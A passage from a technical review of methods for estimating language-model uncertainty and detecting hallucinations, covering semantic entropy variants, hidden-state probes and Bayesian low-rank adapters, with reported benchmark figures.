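which is one minus the average similarity. In the bridge example, with a similarity of 1 within groups and 0 between them, seven answers have degree 7, two have degree 2 and one has degree 1. The degrees add up to 54, so Deg is (100 − 54)/100 = 0.46. This is the chance that two answers picked at random (with replacement) disagree. The quantity D_j/m also gives each answer its own confidence, here 0.7 for 1932 and 0.1 for 1930.

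The other measure, EigV, estimates the number of meanings. It uses the graph Laplacian, a matrix that describes how the points connect:

L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2), EigV = Σ max(0, 1 − λ_k),

where I is the identity matrix, W contains the similarities, D has the degrees on its diagonal, and the λ_k are the eigenvalues of L. With similarities of only 0 and 1, each separate group contributes one eigenvalue of zero and the rest are 1, so EigV is exactly 3 for the bridge answers. It would also be 3 if the groups had four, three and three members, although Deg would rise to 0.66. Intermediate similarities give fractions. Two answers with a similarity of 0.5 count as 1.33 meanings.

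Lin and colleagues found that Deg and EigV performed about equally well and that the choice of similarity measure mattered more. A measure based on the absence of contradiction can fail badly. In one example, a model gave ten explanations for the devastation of the plague of Athens, including "a large flock of birds" and "Soldiers returning from battle". Few of them contradict each other, so the estimated uncertainty was low although most of the answers were poor. A measure based on entailment correctly gave a high estimate. With 20 samples per question, the original LLaMA 13B's accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 62 percent on all questions to about 90 percent on the half with the lowest Deg.

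### Getting more from the samples

Random sampling often produces the same short answer again and again. Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, found that 30 to 50 percent of sampled answers were duplicates when answers were only a few tokens long. They use beam search instead, which returns distinct candidates along with their probabilities. The uncertainty of an answer y is then its average dissimilarity to the candidates b_i:

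U(y) = Σ w_i × (1 − similarity(b_i, y)), where w_i = p(b_i) ÷ Σ p(b_j).

This estimate has no random error, but it ignores every answer outside the beam. This omission causes an error no larger than the total probability of the missing answers, while the typical error from M random samples is at most 1/(2√M). With ten candidates, beam search is therefore sure to be more accurate on average if the candidates cover more than 84 percent of the probability. Only 23 percent of TriviaQA questions met this condition for Gemma 3 4B, but the condition assumes the worst case, and beam search helped more widely than that.

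Fadeeva and colleagues evaluate performance with the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which measures how much answer quality improves as a system discards the most uncertain answers. It is 0 for discarding at random and 1 for a perfect ordering. Averaged over their six models, beam search raised the PRR of the dissimilarity score from 0.42 to 0.45. The advantage became negligible once answers reached about seven tokens. The method also requires token probabilities.

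Semantic entropy also leaves out answers that never came up in the samples. In *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2026) compare two sets of sampled meanings. The first has probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, which leaves 0.2 for meanings that weren't sampled. The second has half those probabilities, which leaves 0.6. Semantic entropy rescales each set to add up to one, so it gives 1.55 bits for both. Their measure assigns the missing probability to the set of all possible meanings and gives 1.83 bits for the first set and 2.20 for the second.

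Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Clustered Self-Assessment*, group the sampled answers by meaning, list one answer from each group as a lettered option, add "None of the above", and have the model choose. The confidence score is the probability the model assigns to the letter for the original answer. With eight extra samples, the average AUROC over seven open-weight models was 0.93 on TriviaQA and 0.84 on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Without grouping, these figures fell to 0.90 and 0.76, because options with compatible meanings split the probability. Without the extra samples, the method reduces to asking the model whether a single answer is true, and the figures were 0.84 and 0.73.

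Clustered Self-Assessment only partly supports the second view. It samples the competing answers, but its score comes from the model's judgement of them, so a model can have low confidence in an answer it gave every time. The method also needs token probabilities, unlike the simplest versions of semantic entropy.

For some tasks, answers can be grouped without a language model. Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, extracted the final number or letter from five responses and computed the entropy from the text alone. On 130 prompts, the AUROC was 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.64 for GPT-4o, though GPT-4o made so few errors that its figure is very uncertain. Five answers can split into groups in only seven ways, so the entropy has seven possible values, and it is zero whenever all five answers agree, even if they are wrong.

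### When a model repeats its mistakes

Proponents of the second view acknowledge its main weakness, which is that a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Farquhar and colleagues, for example, exclude errors that a model learned from false training text. In a University of Oxford announcement (2024), Farquhar warned, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

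Such errors were already common in Kuhn and colleagues' results. The CoQA questions that OPT got wrong had an average of 1.77 distinct answers. If a share f of these questions had one distinct answer and the rest had at least two, the average would be at least 2 − f, so f must be at least 0.23. In nearly a quarter of the errors or more, all ten answers fell into a single group. (Some of these may not be real errors, since the researchers graded answers by how closely their wording matched a reference.)

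*Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, nearly half of the unanimous answers were wrong. It argues that entropy reflects a model's lack of knowledge only if the training data match the real world and the model has learned them without bias.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how these errors change with model size. They called an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer was wrong and 15 random samples all had the same meaning. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, other errors became much rarer as the models grew, but self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly, so they made up a growing share of the remaining errors. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.5, and at a higher temperature some of the unanimous sets of samples would probably have included different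 answers.

They then tested semantic entropy on four models and two datasets. Its AUROC averaged 0.88 when the wrong answers were inconsistent but only 0.46 when they were self-consistent. The second figure follows largely from the definition, because answers that all mean the same thing have a semantic entropy near zero. Token probabilities and self-evaluation also did worse on self-consistent errors, which is more informative because it shows that these errors are harder to detect even without resampling.

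A second model can help, because different models often make different mistakes. When Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6 percent of the time. Tan and colleagues ran the first model's answers through a second model and trained probes on the hidden states of both. On self-consistent errors, the average AUROC rose to 0.86, from 0.81 for a probe on the first model alone. This method requires labelled answers and access to hidden states, though much of resampling's appeal is that it needs neither.

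*Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) proposes a remedy that still uses only text. For each new question, the method finds the most similar questions in a labelled collection and checks how often the model answered them correctly. A small classifier combines this record with existing uncertainty scores, and it consistently outperformed those scores alone. The classifier could lower the confidence of a unanimous answer if the model had failed on similar questions, but not if the mistake was isolated.

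### When a question has several right answers

Disagreement can also occur without any doubt about the facts. Suppose someone asks for an animal that lives in the desert, and four of ten samples answer "camel", three "scorpion" and three "fox". The semantic entropy is 1.09 nats, higher than the 0.80 for the bridge, although all ten answers are right.

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested this with 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question had a single right answer, one had several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War," and one left out so much context that the right response was to ask what the user meant. The table shows the average PRR for GPT-4.1 and four open-weight models.

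| Method | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Deg | 0.555 | 0.394 | 0.372 |
| EigV | 0.580 | 0.420 | 0.427 |

Questions with several right answers made the models look too uncertain, and ambiguous questions made them look too sure. If a model settles on one reading of an ambiguous question and repeats the same answer, its samples agree even though it should have asked for clarification. The PRR of plain sequence probability fell by about as much as that of sampling methods. The dataset contains equal numbers of each type by design, so it doesn't show how often users ask such questions.

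The grouping step causes further false alarms. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) notes that "in the 1920s" and "in the early 20th century" can both be right, but semantic entropy puts them in separate groups because the first entails the second and not the reverse. Farquhar and colleagues found a similar case, where some answers gave the full date of a broadcaster's digital launch and others only the year. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* proposes a graph of the logical relations between answers, so that a more precise answer doesn't count as disagreeing with a vaguer one.

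Longer answers make the problem worse. For Llama 3.1 8B on one set of questions, *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) found a correlation of 0.83 between the average length of the answers and the number of groups. If every answer forms its own group, semantic entropy calculated by counting samples gives every question the same score. The paper instead uses the similarity between each pair of answers, including pairs from different groups.

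None of these changes to the grouping can show whether the question itself is ambiguous. To find out, one can write several clarified versions of the question and sample answers to each. If the answers agree within each version but differ between versions, the variation comes from the question. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026), a paper on medical questions, describes this approach but looks for a more efficient one, because a medical assistant has to respond quickly. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) finds that adding a separate signal of ambiguity makes it easier to predict errors from uncertainty. Training its models requires examples labelled as ambiguous or clear, which many tasks lack.

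### The cost of extra answers

Sampling ten extra answers means generating roughly eleven times as much text as a single answer. Grouping them requires comparing up to 45 pairs, each in both directions, but Kuhn and colleagues note that the NLI model is small enough for this to take little compute compared with the sampling. SelfCheckGPT can take far more compute. Its test passages averaged eight sentences, so the version that asks a language model about each sentence needs about 160 judgements per passage, in addition to generating the 20 extra passages.

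Fewer samples may be enough. Lin and colleagues found that three made it much easier to choose which questions to answer, and Clustered Self-Assessment did well with two. In a University of Oxford announcement, Yarin Gal, who co-wrote both semantic entropy papers, called the extra computation "a small price to pay" where reliability matters. That may be true for a one-sentence answer to a medical question, but repeated answers take much more computation with a reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens before each one. Some researchers avoid the extra answers by training a probe to predict semantic entropy from the hidden states of a single run.

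## The view that hidden states carry more than the output

For each token, Llama 2 7B computes 32 hidden states, one per layer, each with 4,096 numbers, for a total of about 131,000. The model outputs only one token from this computation, and researchers who hold this view expect a probe to recover some of the evidence about errors that the text omits, using a single answer. A simple probe multiplies one hidden state by one list of weights, which takes a few thousand multiplications, while the model needs billions to produce the token.

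In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) measured how much information is lost between a model's hidden states and its output. They gave three models that accept images a scene of cubes, spheres and cylinders, and asked for a one-word answer on whether a certain object was present. A probe on the hidden states of Qwen3-VL 8B identified the object's colour 85 percent of the time, while a probe on the scores for "yes" and "no" was right 14 percent of the time, barely above guessing. But a probe on the scores of about 70 tokens also reached 85 percent. Much of what the written answer omits is therefore still present in the token probabilities, if a researcher can see enough of them. With only the top 20, which several companies provide, accuracy was below 50 percent.

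*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) argues that hidden states contain evidence of errors because information about whether a sentence is true helps a model predict what comes next. A text that says "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to go on to explain that people once believed this, while one that says "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to move on to other planets. A model can still write a false sentence because it generates one token at a time. For example, "Pluto is the smallest" is a plausible opening, but few true sentences begin that way, and GPT-4's completion of it was false.

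### Building a probe

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on several thousand questions with known answers and save its hidden states.
2. Label each answer y = 1 if it is wrong and y = 0 if it is right.
3. Choose the layer and the token whose hidden state h the probe will use.
4. Fit a logistic regression, p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The fitting program looks for the weights w and the constant b that minimise −Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)], plus a penalty on large weights.
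5. Use other labelled answers to set the value of p above which the system flags an answer.

Suppose a hidden state had only three numbers, (0.8, −1.2, 0.5), and the fitted weights were (1.0, −0.5, 2.0) with b = −1.4. Then w·h = 0.8 + 0.6 + 1.0 = 2.4, and p = σ(1.0) = 0.73, so the probe estimates a 73 percent chance that the answer is wrong. A real probe has thousands of weights and could memorise its training examples without the penalty in step 4.

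The labels determine what the probe learns to predict. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, mostly counted an answer as right if it contained the reference answer before any wrong alternative. On one dataset this rule rejected correct answers, so they had a language model grade those answers instead. A probe trained on the faulty labels could have learned to predict the grading mistakes too.

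The best layer to probe varies. Azaria and Mitchell got their best results on prepared sentences from layer 20 of 32 in OPT and layer 16 of 32 in Llama 2. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) found that the best layer in three Qwen3 models was typically 7 to 11 layers before the end. Early layers mostly process the wording, and the last ones mostly prepare the next token. *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (Preiß, 2025) combines all the layers, using a learned weight for each, instead of choosing one. On average, this did better than the other probes in the comparison.

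The choice of which token to probe can matter even more. Orgad and colleagues let models answer freely and tested probes at several token positions. These are the AUROCs for Mistral 7B Instruct.

| Hidden state used | TriviaQA | Mathematical problems |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Last token of the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 |

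The exact answer is the part that determines whether the response is right, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. Finding it in an open-ended response often took an extra call to a language model, which offsets some of the computation saved by using a single pass. A probe on the question doesn't need an answer, but it gives every answer to that question the same score.

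The choice of threshold affects accuracy but not AUROC. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier outputs the probability that a sentence is true. At a threshold of 0.5, it rated too many of OPT's own sentences as true, and raising the threshold to about 0.88 increased its accuracy from 64 to 71 percent.

### Two early designs

Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, SAPLMA, is a small three-layer neural network rather than a logistic regression, and it uses the hidden state of a sentence's last token. They trained it on 6,084 true and false sentences about six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. They made most of the false sentences by swapping in a value from another row of a table, for example giving hydrogen the atomic number 34.

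To check that the classifier, SAPLMA, hadn't just learned facts about one topic, they trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth. Its average accuracy was 71 percent with OPT and 83 percent with Llama 2, where guessing would give 50. OPT was only 54 percent accurate when asked whether each sentence was true, with a few examples in the prompt. The probability OPT assigned to a sentence was also a poor guide to whether it was true. OPT gave "The Earth is flat" a much higher probability than "The world is round and rotates", but SAPLMA put their probabilities of being true at 0.03 and 0.62.

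The classifier did less well on 245 sentences that OPT had written. Even with the better threshold, its accuracy was 71 percent, below the 84 percent that GPT-4 achieved by judging the text alone. SAPLMA is still in use, though, and *LUMOS* (2026) applies it to multiple-choice questions by scoring each option and selecting the highest.

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, changed the probe's target to semantic entropy. For each training question, they sampled ten answers at a temperature of 1, computed the semantic entropy and labelled it high or low, using the threshold that made the values within each group as similar as possible. They then trained a logistic regression to predict the label from the hidden state of one separately generated answer. This method requires extra answers only during training, and nobody has to mark any answer right or wrong.

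The probes predicted high or low semantic entropy with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95, and they did almost as well using only the last token of the question. On familiar datasets, their average performance at detecting wrong answers was within three percentage points of that of probes trained on correctness, for each model tested. They also transferred better than those probes to new datasets. But they were less accurate than semantic entropy itself and, like it, they probably miss mistakes that a model repeats, because those answers are labeled "low" entropy in training.

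### Right answers that a model rarely gives

Orgad and colleagues tested whether a model's hidden states can favour a correct answer that the model rarely gives. They sampled 30 answers to each question, and a probe trained to detect errors chose the one most likely to be correct. The table shows the share of TriviaQA questions that Mistral 7B Instruct got right under three ways of choosing an answer.

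| Type of question | Most probable token at each step | Most common of 30 answers | Probe's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Usually right | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Usually the same wrong answer, but right at least once | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Many different answers, right at least once | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.56 |

One question was which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000. The model answered "Caerleon" 29 times and the correct answer, "Blaenavon", once. The probe chose Blaenavon. Across the questions where the model usually repeated one mistake but was right at least once, the probe chose a correct answer 53 percent of the time, while picking at random would have succeeded 15 percent of the time.

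Orgad and colleagues conclude that a model can encode the right answer and still consistently give a wrong one. They suggest that training for likely text may override whatever favours true text. The probe's gain over taking the most common answer is large for some questions but modest overall, at four percentage points. With the base version of Mistral 7B, the probe did slightly worse than taking the most common answer. Another possible explanation for the gain is that the probe, which was trained on thousands of labelled answers, learned which kinds of answer tend to be wrong, such as the better-known of two towns.

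The same study found that a model's repeated mistakes are harder to detect than inconsistent answers. On TriviaQA, probes for detecting questions to which the model gave many different answers had AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90, compared with 0.59 to 0.67 for questions to which it gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. On this dataset, hidden states therefore seem to help least with the errors that sampling also misses. The gap was smaller on a set of mathematical problems, and for some models it disappeared.

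### Detecting invented names and dates during writing

Most of these experiments used short answers with one fact each. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag individual entities (names, dates and citations) while a model writes a long response. An entity has a definite place in the text, so a probe can score it immediately, whereas a claim may not be complete until the end of the sentence.

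The researchers collected responses to more than 20,000 prompts about people, court cases, scientific topics and literature references. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each entity and labelled it as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. The researchers counted entities with either of the last two labels as hallucinated. A human checker agreed with 84 percent of a sample of 50 labels. In a test with deliberately inserted errors, the labelling system found 81 percent of them and wrongly flagged 16 percent of the unchanged entities.

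The probe is a logistic regression that scores every token, using a layer about 95 percent of the way through the model. An entity's score is the highest score of any of its tokens. Training combines two losses:

(1 − ω) × Σ over tokens of a × ℓ(token label, p) + ω × Σ over entities of ℓ(entity label, highest p in the entity).

Here ℓ is the logistic regression loss for one example, and a is 10 for tokens inside an entity and 1 elsewhere, because most tokens are outside entities. The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 during training. At first the probe learns from every token, which gives it plenty of examples. Later, a high score on one token of a false entity is enough. In "born in 2002", the error may be only in the last two digits, so training the probe to flag "born" would make little sense.

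A stronger version also trains low-rank adapters (LoRA), small matrices added to the model's layers. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Test set | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual responses) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (long medical responses) | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
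| MATH (mathematical reasoning) | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The training data contained no HealthBench or MATH responses. The result on MATH is surprising, since a faulty calculation needn't contain an invented entity. The linear probe's lead was less consistent on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, where token entropy did slightly better on TriviaQA and semantic entropy on MATH. Probes trained only on short answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower on long responses than probes trained on long ones. On short answers, probes trained on long responses trailed those trained on short ones by less than 0.05.

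Obeso and colleagues then had each of five models read text written by the other four. Probes on these readers' hidden states usually came within 0.02 to 0.04 of their AUROC on the reader's own text. Larger models were better detectors, and text from smaller models was easier to check. A probe for Mistral Small 24B did about as well when its training text came from Llama 3.1 8B. These results suggest that the probes depend mostly on what a knowledgeable reader can detect in the text, and much less on traces of how the writer produced it. An open-weight model can therefore be used as an observer of another model's text.

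Unlike a linear probe, adapters can change what the model writes, so Obeso and colleagues added a penalty for moving the token probabilities away from the original model's. With a medium penalty, Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.89 on LongFact. A judge preferred its responses to the original model's 53 percent of the time, so there was no sign of lower quality.

Even the best probe makes many mistakes. On LongFact, the version with adapters found 72 percent of the hallucinated entities when its threshold was set to flag 10 percent of the supported ones. If a response contained 100 entities and 20 were hallucinated, it would flag about 14 of those along with 8 supported ones, so more than a third of its warnings would be false alarms. The researchers also tried stopping Llama 3.3 70B as soon as any token's score passed a threshold. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the unmonitored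 model attempted about 80 percent and got fewer than 30 percent of those right. Stopping it made the remaining answers more reliable, but reducing errors meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct answers.

Because the method focuses on entities, it also doesn't target errors such as a false connection between two real people. Some of the labels do catch these errors because they cover whole phrases.

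### Removing the classifier or extending it

Labelling is the expensive part of these methods. The D-Score, which Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues (2026), in *D-Score*, introduced, has no classifier to train. It puts the hidden states of all the tokens in a text side by side in a matrix H and computes the matrix's singular values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which measure how strongly the hidden states extend in different perpendicular directions. The score is the number of directions that are nearly as strong as the first:

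D = number of i for which σ₁/σᵢ ≤ τ.

For example, if the singular values are 100, 40, 22, 12 and 5 and τ is 10, the ratios are 1, 2.5, 4.5, 8.3 and 20. Four of these are below 10, so D = 4. Raimondi and colleagues expect false text to have a higher score because the hidden states may represent both the claim and information that conflicts with it. They prove that if the conflicting information adds q directions that are strong enough and perpendicular to the existing ones, D rises by at least q. Only experiments can show whether real errors add such directions.

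The results are only slightly encouraging. On three models, the AUROC was 0.63 to 0.67 for passages with factual errors and 0.57 to 0.62 for summaries that had to follow a source document. This was better than an earlier score based on singular values, but far below the trained probes' results on other datasets. The figures come from the best layer for each model, and someone using the method would need labelled examples to choose that layer, τ and the threshold. D also can't exceed the number of tokens, so a long or varied text may have a high score without containing any errors.

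A further test included only the false passages that Llama 3 8B recognised as false when asked, and the AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.73. This fits the theory but limits the method's practical value, because the method works best on errors that a direct question would already reveal.

Mrykhin and Malykh's Prompt Embedding Probes insert a few extra vectors into the model's input, as if they were additional tokens, and train these vectors together with the probe's weights. The model's own weights stay fixed. With five extra vectors of 4,096 numbers each, this method trains 5 × 4,096 + 4,096 + 1 = 24,577 numbers, compared with 4,097 for a linear probe.

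The method reliably beat a linear probe in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. On TriviaQA, the AUROC for Qwen3 32B rose from 0.755 to 0.868. The exception was Qwen3 0.6B on medical exam questions, where both methods performed close to chance. Training takes much longer than for a linear probe, because every adjustment requires running the whole model. It took about 85 minutes on one processor for Qwen3 8B on TriviaQA, and 27 hours for Qwen3 32B on mathematical problems. The extra vectors also change the hidden states, so checking an answer generally requires running the model on it again. Neither method transferred well to very different datasets.

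### What a successful probe shows

A probe can find information that plays no part in the model's answer. In Fedzechkina and colleagues' experiment, a probe on the hidden states could usually classify an object as large or small even when the question was only whether a blue sphere was present, so the answer didn't depend on size. Similarly, a probe that predicts errors may be detecting a rare name or a difficult topic rather than anything the model uses to judge its own answer.

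To test whether SAPLMA was only memorising labels, Azaria and Mitchell shuffled the true and false labels and retrained it. It could fit only 62.5 percent of the shuffled labels, compared with 86.4 percent of the real ones, so memorisation alone doesn't explain its success. They also trained the same classifier on the output of BERT, an older and smaller language model, and got 54 percent accuracy. The wording of the sentences was therefore not enough for the classifier to work with BERT, although a larger model might have found more clues in it.

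Another control is to change the input and check that the probe responds as it should. Kossen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B passages that contained the answers to TriviaQA questions. The model's accuracy rose from 26 to 78 percent, its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's predictions fell too, although its training data had included no such passages. The same researchers found that a set of biomedical questions allowed a shortcut, because many were yes-or-no questions, which have few possible answers and so tend to have low semantic entropy. A probe could get a high AUROC by recognising the type of question, which probably explains why even probes on early layers did well.

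Orgad and colleagues compared probes with a simple score based on the output. When they tested the probes on other datasets, this score could match most of the accuracy that remained. Without the comparison, they could have mistaken that accuracy for evidence of a general signal of truth in the hidden states.

These controls make a probe's success harder to explain away, but they don't show that the model uses the information. To test that, researchers must alter the hidden states and check whether the output changes. Obeso and colleagues cite interpretability studies that found directions in hidden states linked to whether a model recognises a name. These directions affected whether the model tried to answer or declined, which is evidence that models use at least some of this information.

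## The view that uncertainty requires more than one set of weights

The methods described so far all use a single trained model. Researchers who hold the Bayesian view object that many other settings of its weights would have fitted the training data about as well. Models with those other weights should give the same answer to a question if the data settle it, but may differ if the data don't. On this view, a lack of knowledge shows up as differences between the answers of different models, not between several answers from one model.

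*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) gives the example of a weather forecaster, who may be very certain that the chance of rain is 50 percent, or may have a best estimate of 20 percent but be very uncertain about it because data are scarce. A language model that gives an answer a probability of 0.5 could be in either position, and resampling its answers can't show which.

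A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible weights θ. Bayes' rule shifts probability towards the weights that fit the training data D, which gives the posterior, p(θ | D). The prediction for an input x averages over the posterior:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ.

Nobody can compute this integral for a large network, so researchers average the predictions of a few models, often ten, that they hope are typical of the posterior.

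### Splitting the entropy

Let p_n(y) be the probability that the n-th of N models gives to answer y, and let p̄(y) be the average over the models. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, gives the average distance of the models from p̄:

(1/N) Σ_n Σ_y p_n(y) ln [p_n(y) / p̄(y)].

Splitting the logarithm produces two terms. The first, with ln p_n(y), is minus the average of the models' entropies. In the second, averaging p_n(y) over the models gives p̄(y), so the term becomes −Σ p̄(y) ln p̄(y), the entropy of the average prediction. Therefore

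total entropy H(p̄) = average entropy (1/N) Σ H(p_n) + disagreement.

The disagreement term is the mutual information between the answer and the weights. It measures how much learning the true answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about which weights are right. Researchers usually interpret the average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information as epistemic uncertainty.

Consider two ensembles, each with two models that choose between two answers.

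| Models' probabilities | Average | Total entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

In the first ensemble, each model has an entropy of −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325 nats. The two ensembles have the same average prediction, but the disagreement in the first suggests that someone should look the answer up, while both models in the second give the two outcomes equal probability.

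### Making several models affordable

A classic deep ensemble trains several complete networks from different random starting points. With Llama 2 7B, each extra member would add 7 billion weights. Researchers therefore vary only low-rank adapters, which leave a weight matrix W₀ fixed and add the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA.

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, A and B together have 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W₀. The simplest method is an adapter ensemble, in which researchers fine-tune several adapters on the same data with different random seeds, run the model once with each, and average the probabilities.

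Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, introduced Laplace-LoRA, which needs only one adapter:

1. Fine-tune an adapter in the usual way.
2. Estimate F, a matrix that describes how sharply the loss curves around the trained weights. In a flat direction the data hardly constrain the weights.
3. Treat the posterior as a Gaussian centred on the trained adapter, with covariance Σ = (F + λI)⁻¹. The number λ sets the strength of the prior, and the training data can determine it.
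4. For a new question, approximate the model's answer scores as linear in the adapter's weights, which turns the Gaussian over weights into a Gaussian over scores. Draw scores from it, apply the softmax and average the probabilities.

Suppose an adapter had a single weight, with F = 24 and λ = 1. Its variance would be 1/25 and its standard deviation 0.2. If the gap between the scores of two answers changes by 10 for each unit of this weight, the gap has a standard deviation of 2. A gap of 3 gives a probability of 0.953. Gaps one standard deviation lower and higher, 1 and 5, give probabilities of 0.731 and 0.993, which average 0.862, so averaging over plausible weights lowers the confidence. A real adapter for Llama 2 7B has about 6 million weights. The full F would be far too large to store, so Yang and colleagues approximate it layer by layer.

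Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *BLoB*, argue that this two-stage procedure depends too heavily on the weights where ordinary training happened to stop. Their method, Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation by Backpropagation, learns the spread during fine-tuning. Each entry of A has a mean M and a standard deviation Ω, while B keeps single values. At each training step, the program draws random noise ε, sets A = M + Ω × ε entry by entry, and adjusts M, Ω and B to reduce

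−log P(data | A, B) + KL(distribution of A ‖ prior).

Optimising the first term alone would tend to shrink Ω towards zero, and the second term penalises that. To answer a question, the program usually draws ten versions of A and averages their predictions.

*Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method, TFB, that adds noise to a trained adapter. TFB rescales the noise so that a single number, σ, controls its size in the full weight matrix. A binary search then finds the largest σ that keeps the change in loss on a set of familiar questions within a tolerance, which was 0.3 percent in the main experiments. Shi and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the loss and the prior, this search has the same solution as a form of the optimisation that BLoB performs.

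On BoolQ, a set of about 10,000 yes-or-no questions, TFB's search took 1,452 seconds, compared with 7,251 for BLoB, and used about half as much memory. But the search needs a trained adapter, and training one took 6,489 seconds. TFB therefore saves time only for someone who already has an adapter.

In *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025) use Bayesian linear regressions, without adapters, to predict each layer's hidden state from the previous one. They fit one set of regressions on questions the model got right and another on questions it got wrong, then check which set better fits a new answer. On multiple-choice questions with Llama 3.1 8B, this method had an AUROC of 0.812, compared with 0.811 for a similar classifier on the raw hidden states.

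### Results on shifted data

The three papers on Laplace-LoRA, BLoB and TFB test unfamiliar questions in the same way. They fine-tune a model on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, then test it on other school science questions (a small shift) and on college or professional subjects (a large one). In Yang and colleagues' tests of Llama 2 7B on six shifted datasets, the average ECE was 0.300 for an ordinary adapter, 0.263 for an ensemble of three and 0.165 for Laplace-LoRA, with similar accuracy.

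Shi and colleagues compared all the methods on Llama 3.1 8B. The last column is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right answer. Lower numbers are better throughout.

| Method | ECE, school science (ARC-Challenge) | ECE, college chemistry | NLL, college chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 0.145 | 0.325 | 1.91 |
| Adapter ensemble | 0.114 | 0.189 | 1.40 |
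| Laplace-LoRA | 0.078 | 0.145 | 1.27 |
| BLoB | 0.056 | 0.167 | 1.34 |
| TFB on an ordinary adapter | 0.065 | 0.146 | 1.39 |

All the methods reduce overconfidence, but their NLL remains high. The chemistry questions have four options, so assigning each a probability of 0.25 gives an NLL of ln 4 = 1.386. The ensemble and TFB did no better than that, and Laplace-LoRA and BLoB did only slightly better. In Yang and colleagues' tests on law, Laplace-LoRA reduced the NLL from 2.12 to 1.74, which is still worse than uniform guessing.

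The ranking of methods also depends on the implementation. An ensemble of three adapters on Llama 2 7B had an ECE of 0.185 on ARC-Challenge in Yang and colleagues' study but 0.076 in Wang and colleagues' study. In that second study, BLoB had a lower ECE than Laplace-LoRA on two of the four shifted datasets and a higher one on the other two.

*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader comparison on Qwen3 models. It includes temperature scaling, a simple method that uses labelled validation questions to choose one temperature for an ordinary adapter. On OpenBookQA, temperature scaling was competitive with BLoB and TFB at every model size. The Bayesian methods helped most when training data were scarce. On Winogrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, the results of all the methods converged as the training set grew.

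Samplawski and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-VL 8B on questions about radiology images and then added heavy noise to the test images. Ordinary adapters still had low entropy on questions they answered incorrectly, while BLoB, Laplace-LoRA and TFB gave much less certain predictions. Temperature scaling was competitive here too. They conclude that it is probably the simpler choice for anyone who mainly wants a calibrated classifier.

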